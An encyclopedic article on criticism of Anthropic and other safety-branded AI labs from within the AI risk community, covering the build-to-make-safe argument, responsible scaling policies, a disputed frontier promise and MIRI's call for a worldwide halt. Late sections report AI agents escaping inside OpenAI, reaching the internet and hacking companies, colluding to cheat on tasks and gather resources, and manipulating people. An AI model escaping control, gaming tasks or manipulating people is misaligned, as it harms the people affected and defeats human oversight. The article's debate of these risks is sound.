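# Criticism of safety-branded AI labs from within the AI risk community

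## The AI risk community, its labs and its critics

The AI risk community is a loose network of researchers, funders, campaigners and online forum users who believe advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Its members, and people close to them, helped found several of the companies that now build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. People in the field call these companies "labs", although they sell products. A lab is safety-branded if it presents its concern about catastrophe as a reason to trust it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest example.

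Other members of the same community think the labs are making the catastrophe more likely. Some have written long critiques on the community's forums, some have protested in the street, and some want governments to stop the work. These critics share the labs' stated belief about the danger, so a lab cannot answer them by calling the danger science fiction. The two sides disagree about what someone who holds that belief should do.

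### The shared premise

People in the AI risk community believe that AI systems more capable than people may pursue aims nobody chose, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent this. The belief rests partly on how modern AI systems are made. Developers train a system by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Good scores are evidence of how the system behaves in the situations the developers tried, but much weaker evidence of how it will behave in unfamiliar ones, or if it is clever enough to recognise a test.

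Alignment is the problem of making a system's aims match what people intend. In a weak system, a mismatch is a nuisance, because people notice it and retrain the system. A system that can out-plan its overseers might stop them from doing either. This is why the AI risk community talks about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

The labs have put much of this in writing themselves. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic compared the situation to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. It added that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. Two months later the heads of three leading labs, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed the Center for AI Safety's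 one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories, who also included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In August 2026 Fortune (2026) still counted Lila Ibrahim, a signatory and Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, among the technology leaders "sounding the alarm".

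People who accept the premise still disagree about a great deal, above all how hard alignment is. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told TIME in 2023 that he saw a 70% chance of a solution by 2028. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the community's oldest research group, is near the pessimistic extreme. MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspend frontier research.

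Anthropic declined to give a number. It described a range of scenarios, from one in which existing safety techniques are nearly enough to one in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. In the worst case, it wrote, its job would be to gather the evidence and warn others.

Much of the disagreement follows from these estimates. Building carefully and learning along the way can seem reasonable to someone who shares Legg's estimate, but not to someone who shares MIRI's. The estimates don't explain all of it, though, because a critic can be fairly hopeful about alignment and still object that a lab has broken a promise.

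### How the community helped to found the labs

DeepMind came first, in London in 2010. Hassabis and his two co-founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the brain can do, and few investors were interested. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and the community's best-known early writer, introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million. The founders believed that their understanding of the risks uniquely placed them to protect the world. When they sold the company to Google for $650 million, they insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook had offered the founders more money but refused the conditions.

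OpenAI grew out of unease about Google's purchase of DeepMind. Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind partly because he feared what it might build, and he lost his influence there when Google bought it. He and Altman started OpenAI as a rival in December 2015. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit that had no need to earn a return and would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. It said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly".

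The announcement survives in two slightly different versions. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risks, reproduces it with AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own site the sentence ends at "as possible", which may only be an editor's cut. The change in OpenAI's structure was more significant. By 2019 it had set up a for-profit company under the non-profit and taken $1 billion from Microsoft.

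Dario Amodei led the work on GPT-3, a large language model (a system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text) that OpenAI released in 2020. He thought the Microsoft deal was making OpenAI too commercial. According to five people who spoke to Metz and colleagues, he and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out, failed, and left. They founded Anthropic in early 2021. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that at least nine colleagues joined Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its former vice-president of safety and policy. Metz and colleagues put the founding group at about fifteen.

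Anthropic answered the objection that labs were themselves the danger by arguing that safety research needs frontier models. In its view, some of the worst problems might appear only in systems near human level, and some safety techniques work only on large models, so a cautious group that stayed far behind would be studying the wrong systems. It also had a market strategy, the "race to the top", in which it would lead so that rivals and lawmakers copied its safety practices.

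The community's funders backed Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds much research on AI risk, led its first round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a large donor to effective altruism, also invested. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has come to rank AI catastrophe among the most pressing problems. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and another donor in the movement, led the next round, which raised $580 million when Anthropic had around 40 staff.

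Career advisers also sent people to work at the labs. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that grew out of effective altruism, advises people who want their work to do good, and many in the community follow its advice. Its *Should you work at a leading AI company?* recommends considering such jobs because many of the roles could reduce the chance of a catastrophe, but warns that some could do substantial harm. 80,000 Hours had published an earlier version in June 2023 and revised it by May 2024, because events in between had made its advisers more worried. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) summed up their view as "it's complicated".

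Critics see a pattern in this history. People who fear AI start a lab, the lab needs more money than the community can supply, a large technology company provides it, and the next group of worried people starts another lab in response. DeepMind and OpenAI fit this pattern. Anthropic also came to depend on outside capital, accepting investments of $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google by the end of 2023. The investments don't by themselves show that Anthropic gave up anything important in return.

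### Why most of the criticism falls on Anthropic

OpenAI and Google DeepMind get their share, but Anthropic now draws the most, and there are several plausible reasons.

Anthropic has put more in writing that critics can check. In *Core views*, it committed to making every effort to keep its safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It also wrote that people should act as though alignment might be close to unsolvable until they have sufficient evidence otherwise. Critics can therefore judge Anthropic by standards it set for itself, which they could not do with a company that never claimed to follow them.

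Members of the community also have a stake in the answer because they invested in Anthropic, took jobs there and urged their friends to apply. If the company is making matters worse, they share the blame. Anthropic has also changed a good deal since then. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research, selling it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic now competes at the frontier, so misjudging it would do more harm. The critics' motives are probably also tactical, since they expect people who already agree with them about the stakes to listen.

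Of the labs' promises, critics examine most closely the responsible scaling policy (RSP), in which a developer publicly ties further training or release to safeguards that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. Scaling means training larger models with more computing power. The company lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to somebody who wants to build a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. For each level of capability it specifies safeguards, such as security good enough to stop thieves from copying the model. If the tests find the capability before the safeguards are ready, the company holds back the release or stops training until they are. This kind of promise is called an if-then commitment. Anthropic announced in March 2023 that it planned to make one, and that September it published the first policy called an RSP. OpenAI and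 Google DeepMind followed with policies under other titles. These policies appeal partly because people who disagree about when the danger will arrive can still agree in advance on how to respond. Their obvious weakness is that the company writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the policy.

### The organisations

MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, spent most of its history on technical research into how to build AI far smarter than humans without causing a catastrophe. It began scaling back that research in late 2020, having concluded that the whole field was moving too slowly. In 2023 it turned to persuading governments and the public that frontier development has to stop.

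PauseAI, a volunteer campaign group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, organises protests and lobbies politicians for an international pause. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) works on policy and public campaigns. In an open letter in March 2023, it asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco led by Dan Hendrycks, published the extinction statement two months later.

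METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures what AI systems can do without human help. It has tested models for the labs and helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy (RSP). Yudkowsky started the forum LessWrong in 2009. In a 2011 interview there, Legg put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. Lab employees and their critics still argue on the forum, often at length and in the same comment thread.

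### Who counts as a connected critic

The political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the idea of the connected critic its best-known form in the 1980s, in lectures published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values. He argued, in Kirkus Reviews' summary, that good social critics earn their authority "by arguing with their fellows from inside a shared and particular culture". One objection is that a person can belong to a community without being loyal to it. This matters here because some of the labs' harshest critics belong to the AI risk community but feel no loyalty to the companies.

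A connected critic accepts that advanced AI could cause extinction or permanent loss of control, and has worked, argued, been funded or campaigned among people who hold that view. The definition does not require loyalty. An outside critic rejects the premise that AI poses these risks, or does not rely on it, and judges the labs on other grounds.

Former lab employees can be critics from inside or outside the AI risk community. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, had written about AI catastrophe on LessWrong for years and passes both tests. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She is an outside critic because her criticism of the labs concerns harm to people alive now, and she regards talk of extinction as a distraction.

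Hinton is harder to classify. Legg told TIME that Hinton and Bengio both thought he was "pretty crazy" for expecting human-level AI so soon, but both changed their minds in 2023. Hinton now accepts the premise, but he came to it after a career in universities and at Google. His signature on the CAIS statement doesn't make him a member of the network, since Bill Gates also signed it. He is neither a connected critic nor an outside one. His agreement arguably counts for more than a member's, because he had no friends or funders in the community to please when he formed his view. Bengio has since moved closer to the network. LawZero, the non-profit he launched in 2025, took money from FLI and Tallinn, and he probably now passes both tests.

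Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that large language models are unreliable and will not lead to human-like intelligence. He signed FLI's letter and often judges a lab the same way its connected critics do. But he is an outside critic, because his main complaints, that the labs oversell their products and escape regulation, don't depend on AI posing a risk of extinction.

A lab employee who publicly criticises their employer can pass both tests, but the tests don't measure independence. Pay and shares give employees a reason to go easy on the company, and confidentiality limits what they can disclose, though they also know things that nobody outside the company knows. It seems fair to give more weight to the faults an employee concedes than to their defence of the company.

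## The argument for building dangerous technology in order to make it safer

Safety-branded labs defend their work by comparing two futures, one in which they build powerful AI alongside everyone else and one in which only everyone else does. Anthropic has made the case most fully, in *Core views*, in 2023 and again in several texts from the autumn of 2026. It comes down to four premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not the careful lab does.
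2. Research into making such AI safe needs frontier models to work on.
3. A careful lab at the frontier raises its rivals' standards and shapes the law.
4. A careful lab is likelier than its rivals to handle the decisive systems well, meaning the systems whose behaviour settles whether people stay in control.

The conclusion is that the world is at less risk with the lab than without it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives this as the idea behind Anthropic's founding. The argument can succeed without every premise, because research, influence and careful handling are separate benefits and one of them might be enough. But these benefits justify the lab only if somebody would build the technology anyway, since a lab that could prevent it by staying out would have no excuse for joining in. Together, the benefits must also outweigh any harm the lab does by speeding up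 the race.

### Somebody will build it anyway

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He thinks the useful question is how organisations build AI, since many of them now can.

Critics within the AI risk community answer that if dangerous AI is coming "anyway", that is partly the labs' own doing. Anthropic's account of its origins gives them some support. Anthropic wrote that in 2019 several of its future founders worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as developers add computing power and data. Partly because of those results, the same team led the training of GPT-3. Critics on the community's forums argue that no other company was then ready to train language models on that scale. They say Google's executives and Chinese investors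 held back until ChatGPT succeeded. One critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. The difference might have been smaller, because Google had invented the transformer, the design these models use, and some of its researchers were already asking for the computing power to scale it up.

The labs can reply that, whatever was true in 2019, the technology has since spread. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic said GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched its own Mythos models at exploiting software flaws. The reply seems right as far as it goes, because the other labs would carry on if Anthropic closed tomorrow.

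The labs might still be able to stop together. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares the community's fears and writes about the labs almost daily, wants him to separate those two claims. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* repeats a request from another blogger, Scott Alexander, that Amodei state whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Saying that he would might make a pause slightly more feasible. Mowshowitz presumes that he would not, in which case inevitability isn't his main reason for building.

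Nobody knows how much the labs could have agreed on among themselves. In one forum exchange, a critic gave Anthropic perhaps a 10% chance of having reached a meaningful agreement with OpenAI and Google if it had really tried, and thought the company should have hired full-time negotiators to pursue one. Another participant put the chance at 1 or 2%.

### Safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic named two safety techniques that need a large model: Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other in front of a judge. It also wanted to work at the frontier because researchers need to see how their methods change as models grow, and because it expected that, if future models turn out to be very dangerous, only large models would provide convincing evidence of it. Finally, it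 wanted an organisation with practice in moving safety research into real products quickly.

Critics can grant most of this and still object that much safety work doesn't require a frontier lab. Theoretical work doesn't, and much of the research into what happens inside a model uses small models. Outsiders can also study frontier models without building them. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access", and the evaluators have since begun work.

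But a company has to let them in. A lab with no interest in safety might refuse, and even willing labs hold back. According to Mowshowitz, the labs have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. So Anthropic has a point when it says that somebody at the frontier must care about the research. That is a reason for some safety-minded people to work inside frontier labs, but showing that they should start a new one takes a further argument.

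In defence of not having paused earlier, Amodei now says the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This supports the premise for 2026. But if the frontier models of 2023 taught so little, safety research was a poor reason for building them at the time. Building them gave Anthropic staff, experience and a place at the frontier when the useful models arrived, which are benefits of competing rather than of safety research.

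Safety research can also make a product better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as alignment work and made chatbots much more useful to customers. Anthropic acknowledged that people in AI safety often argue over whether RLHF was "really" safety research, but said it was, because later techniques, including Constitutional AI, depended on it. Even if Anthropic is right, the critics' complaint still applies, because a real advance in safety can also bring in money for the next, larger model.

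### A careful leader pulls the others up

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, accused Anthropic of acting inconsistently with its own warnings. Amodei replied on X with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, and based his defence mainly on the race to the top. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the forces behind it are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier".

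Amodei's November essay describes how those forces work. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and detailed analyses of risk that help the public supervise the industry better. It also competes for staff, and when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

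The recruiting story is plausible, but Amodei is the only source for it here, and he has an interest in it being true. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out that an applicant who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to name the practice whether or not it mattered to him. If it didn't, the rival learns something false about what recruits want. The example usually given for the race to the top is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's RSP with similar policies. That is some evidence, though METR might have spread the idea without Anthropic. The causal claim deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach, an outside commentator, calls it the "load-bearing" part of the company's case.

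Critics' main objection is that a strong competitor speeds everyone up. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He describes this as a tension that Anthropic has handled imperfectly for six years and believes its record vindicates the strategy. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and one to the top, and draws its rivals into both. He considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, so he thinks the tradeoff is bad. He also points to a footnote in which Amodei allows that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. A lab could therefore get some of the benefit from second place while doing less to speed up the field. Judging that option would require knowing how much smaller the benefit and the acceleration would be, and nobody has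 measured either.

A few people have argued that a second strong lab slows the field down. *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a LessWrong post of April 2024, bases this argument on how investors would respond. If OpenAI alone has the best model, it can charge what it likes, and investors will give it X billion dollars. If Anthropic has a comparable product, neither company can charge as much and investors can't tell which will win, so each might get only a third of X. The industry would then raise only two-thirds as much. The argument holds if investors believe the potential profits are fixed, but a second success can also persuade them that the potential profits are larger. Dubach records that investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion five months later, so competition doesn't appear to have left the industry short of capital.

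Being at the frontier gets a company a hearing from lawmakers. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in SB 53, California's AI safety law, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But influence can also weaken standards. In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. It would have let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model, and would have overridden some state laws on AI safety. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that a company that circulates a bill reveals what terms it would accept, and that these terms were too weak. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft left out things the company wants, that any override of state law should be narrow, and that the company would revise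 the text.

### A careful lab will handle the decisive systems better

The last premise is that the company can be trusted to stop. Amodei believes people can build AI safely, and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Critics doubt that the company would, because they expect competitive pressure to outweigh caution.

The moment to stop may be hard to recognise. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A lab would then have to give up its lead on ambiguous evidence, just when that lead was most valuable. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of why Amodei expects to recognise in time when to stop. Andy Matuschak, an independent software researcher, made a related complaint in *Anthropic*, his notes on *Core views*. He observed that founders, funders, employees and the company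 itself would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that Anthropic had not explained how it would resist them.

Both sides can cite Anthropic's recent conduct. In November 2026, two months after Amodei called for a slower pace, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before. Weeks later, Anthropic delayed the start of its next frontier model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100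 others were to follow.

According to the same announcement, Amodei wants the law to require labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve its successors, while Anthropic plans to try 14 days on its own. A simpler reading than hypocrisy, which a critic could allege, is that Amodei means what he says about the danger and that competition limits what he will do about it. Both readings are compatible with the premise, which requires only that Anthropic be more careful than its rivals. Mowshowitz grants that a company can be "the best given the alternatives" and still fall short of what the situation demands. In his view, Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks its methods can solve the problems, difficult as they are, but someone who thinks the problems are much harder than that will find the situation grim whichever lab is ahead.

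### The alleged promise not to push the frontier

For Anthropic's first few years, many people in the AI risk community believed that it would keep up with the best models for research but would not push the frontier forward. Anthropic may never have promised this, but the dispute over the supposed promise did more than any other to damage trust in the company's caution.

People had reasons to believe that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In *Core views*, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish its capabilities work because it did not want to speed up progress in that area. Amodei had said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that the company shouldn't race ahead, build models far bigger than other organisations' or stir up excitement about them. Some people had heard more in private. Moskovitz, the early investor, came away from talking to Amodei believing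 in a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", in words quoted by commenters on *Anthropic AI made the right call*.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer well known on LessWrong, then described a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022. He had understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier but release only second-best ones and wait for someone else to move first. A later critic reported that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive and another early investor, had formed the same impression as Moskovitz.

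Investors may have heard something different. A pitch deck that leaked in 2023 predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Branwen saw no strict contradiction, since a lab can train the best model without selling it. Others doubted that any company had raised billions of dollars on a plan to offer the second-best product.

In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3, announcing that the new models set "new industry benchmarks" and that the largest, Opus, beat its peers on most of the common tests. It also hypothesized that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes. For GPT-4, however, Anthropic had used the scores of the original version, then a year old. A newer version did better than Opus on every test for which both had results. Critics said Anthropic had misled people, either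 by overselling Opus or, if Opus was ahead, by having let them think it would not take the lead.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, disputed this account. In the *Anthropic AI made the right call* thread, he wrote that he had talked regularly to senior staff before he joined and had never heard of such a commitment. Staff had said they wanted to think carefully about releases, which he took as general thoughts about strategy. He attributed the belief that one existed to "an honest miscommunication coupled to a game of telephone". A critic in the thread offered to bet against that explanation and said another employee had told him the idea was widespread inside the company in 2022. Hubinger, who had seen the employee's words, thought the critic was misdescribing them.

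Defenders also pointed to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which tied scaling to the company's safeguards and did not mention staying behind rivals. Critics replied that readers could not have learned from it that an earlier policy had ended.

A formal promise seems unlikely, because nobody has produced one in writing and an employee with good access had never heard of it. Pure rumour also seems unlikely, because Moskovitz and Branwen both traced their belief to Amodei himself, although their accounts are not fully independent, since Branwen spoke up only after Moskovitz's was public. Most likely, Amodei described an intention in terms that reassured people who cared about it, and the company did little to correct them once the intention had changed. Meanwhile, people gave Anthropic money, work and goodwill partly because of that belief. One commenter thought they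 should have known that no company with hundreds of staff and billions in investment could keep such a commitment for long.

The release of Claude 3 ended that belief, but most respondents to a LessWrong poll discussed in the thread did not think that deploying the model had increased the risk from AI. Their complaint was about honesty, and it made them more suspicious of Anthropic's later assurances.

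### An invented example

Two people can agree about how Anthropic has behaved and still disagree about whether the company should exist. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose that either the world halts frontier development or some lab builds the decisive system. Let h be the chance of a successful halt, and s the chance that the careful lab decides the outcome if there is no halt. Let r_h be the risk of catastrophe after a halt, r_lab the risk if the careful lab decides the outcome, and r_other the risk if another lab does. Then:

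Risk = h·r_h + (1 − h)·[s·r_lab + (1 − s)·r_other]

In this example, r_h is 0.02. Adding the careful lab raises s from zero to 0.3 but lowers h from 0.20 to 0.10, because the lab is one more company to bring into an agreement and its reputation makes a halt look less necessary. The hopeful observer thinks alignment is hard but manageable, while the pessimist thinks almost nobody could do it, which is close to MIRI's view.

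| Observer | r_lab | r_other | Risk without the lab | Risk with the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.324 | 0.308 |
| Pessimistic | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.764 | about 0.852 |

The hopeful observer should want the lab to exist, and the pessimist should want it to close. Both think the lab is safer than its rivals, and they agree about how it affects the chance of a halt, but they disagree about how much its greater care reduces the risk. For the hopeful observer, the lab adds 0.038 to the risk by making a halt less likely and removes 0.054 by being more careful. For the pessimist, it adds 0.093 and removes only about 0.005. To want the lab to exist, the pessimist would have to believe that it could reduce its own risk from 0.93 to about 0.61.

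These results depend heavily on the assumption that the lab halves the chance of a halt. Anthropic could dispute that, since it promised in *Core views* to sound the alarm if safety techniques failed, and a warning from a leading developer might make a halt more likely. If h stays at 0.20 with the lab, even the pessimist's risk falls slightly, from 0.764 to about 0.759.

The formula also treats the rivals' risk as fixed, which leaves out both the race to the top and the charge that Anthropic speeds everyone up. If a faster race raised r_other from 0.40 to just 0.43, the hopeful observer would no longer have a case for the lab. The pessimist would support the lab if its example lowered r_other from 0.95 to about 0.81. Nobody can estimate these quantities to within a few hundredths, so the hopeful observer's conclusion is fragile.

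The formula leaves out several other considerations. It counts only catastrophe, so it ignores the diseases AI might cure, and it doesn't separately count the authoritarian control that Amodei fears. It also ignores when the decisive system arrives, although a few more years might let researchers lower every r. Finally, it considers only total risk, whereas some critics think a company has no right to expose everyone to a 20% chance of catastrophe without their consent, even if its rivals would expose them to 40%.

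## MIRI's case for a worldwide halt

MIRI largely shares the view of the pessimist in the invented example, who expected a careful lab to end in catastrophe almost as surely as a careless one. It wants governments to stop everyone from building AI smarter than people. Its researchers spent most of two decades trying to make such AI safe, so this demand partly reflects their assessment of their own work.

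### From research to persuasion

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the institute to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky later examined this assumption, decided he had been completely wrong, and turned the institute towards alignment in about 2003.

In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI listed its earlier efforts. It first built communities of people worried about extinction. In 2013 it began working on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would behave, and in 2017 it started research that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

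Yudkowsky said much the same in public, but more bleakly. On 1 April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls the post ostensibly an April Fools' joke, but its despair was real. That June Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect failure. One of them, that people have to get alignment right on the first try that matters, later became central to MIRI's case for a halt.

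In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He had declined to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The article was TIME's most-visited page for a week. Later that year Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking the participants, including MIRI's new chief executive, how likely they thought a doomsday was.

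MIRI had not expected such a receptive audience. It became slightly more hopeful about politics as it continued to lose hope in research, so its January 2024 update prioritized policy and communication over research. MIRI still thought its policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote. She thought MIRI's advantage lay in research, and that it would achieve more by persuading scientific advisers and decision makers at the labs than by making philosophical arguments to the public.

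In May 2024, Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, wrote the plan that followed. Its aim was to "convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide" (MIRI 2024). Duleba expected ordinary political bargaining to weaken any strong law until it was useless, so MIRI would say exactly what it believed and accept that some people would stop inviting it. She added that many people at more diplomatic organisations agree with MIRI in private but say something weaker in public, a claim outsiders can't check. MIRI would leave protests to others, although some of its staff attend them.

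The institute is tiny beside the companies it wants to stop. In its end-of-year update for 2024, MIRI projected spending of $5.6 million.

### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares, now MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Soares qualifies the title's claim in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, where he limits it to AI built with "anything remotely like the current techniques" and calls everyone's death the most likely outcome rather than a certain one.

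The argument begins with training. Rewarding good outputs strengthens whatever inner tendencies produced them, and nobody can yet identify most of those tendencies from the numbers inside the system. The book compares this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. Humans came to like sweet food because sweetness used to be a sign of energy, and they later invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Someone who knew only what evolution selected for would have had trouble predicting that.

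Soares told the Brazilian magazine Exame that AI systems learn tendencies rather than follow instructions (*'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'*, 2026). He said that when developers train a system on hundreds of millions of hard problems, it absorbs any behaviour that helps to solve them, including cheating and gathering resources.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) think events have borne this out. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, written for the book's anniversary, lists several incidents. In May 2026, they write, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) began breaking loose inside OpenAI and soon reached the internet, and in July they started hacking other companies. They also report that groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources, and that agents manipulated people in a similar incident at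 Anthropic.

These incidents are good evidence for the claim about training, since training produced behaviour that no developer wanted. They are weaker evidence about the goals a far more capable system would have, because an agent that cheats on a test may have no goal beyond passing it.

Soares says that if a system does have other aims and becomes much more capable than people, it wouldn't need to hate them to harm them. It would want the same resources that people need, and "it's a competition we would lose". Even unconvinced readers tend to grant this step. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* calls it the book's strongest argument, and agrees that a superintelligence with long-term goals and no particular wish for people to flourish would mean "game over". The reviewer wished the book had done much more to explain and defend its other assumptions.

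The most distinctive premise is that nobody could repair the first serious failure. Engineers normally make a technology safe by letting it fail, finding out why and building a better one. That works for AI as long as people can switch the system off afterwards. "Today's AIs are safe because, if they tried to destroy humanity, they would fail," Soares told Exame. Every test takes place while that is still true, but the system must also behave well once it could succeed, and no test can safely reproduce that situation. The book compares this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but can't physically reach for repairs after launch.

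If there is only one try, a builder needs a very good plan beforehand, and MIRI says no lab has one. Zvi Mowshowitz came away with the same opinion from an October 2026 conference of lab staff, officials and researchers. *The Curve Bends You* describes the labs' approach as fixing the faults of current models and then having those models work out how to align their successors. "The plan is no plan," he writes. A model might mean well and still get alignment wrong, and each generation would pass its mistakes to the next. Soares compares the labs' safety teams to alchemists who install extractor fans, which help but don't make the potion of immortality work.

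Anthropic's staff concede part of MIRI's case. In November 2025, Evan Hubinger, the alignment researcher who disputed the alleged promise not to push the frontier, published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal company document. The two sides disagree about whether a lab can find the solution while it continues to build AI.

### Why good intentions hardly count

If MIRI's premises are right, it matters little who runs the lab. A careful company can run more tests than its rivals, install better safeguards and hire more people to look for trouble, but it does all this with systems too weak to overpower humanity. Like every other company, it then gets only one try with a system that is strong enough, and it understands that system just as poorly. A careful company might be more willing to stop, but stopping is what MIRI already asks for.

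That is why the book's title includes the word "anyone", and why this criticism of Anthropic would be the same even if Amodei were honest about everything.

MIRI's call for a halt requires less pessimism than its claim that everyone will die if superhuman AI is built. Someone might need to see only a 10% chance of extinction to want governments to halt AI development. Soares compares his book's title to a warning that everyone will die if the bus goes over the cliff. There might be a tree on the way down, he told Exame, but sensible people stop the bus before they discuss the exact odds. In the LessWrong discussion of *More Was Possible*, a hostile review of the book, one reader compared the whole debate to virologists arguing over whether to make diseases deadlier while the rest of society asks whether they are insane.

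The conclusion that a lab's care is nearly worthless requires estimates close to the pessimist's in the invented example. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects no halt can still want a careful lab that would lower it to 5%. The bus comparison doesn't apply to this case, because it assumes that somebody can stop the bus.

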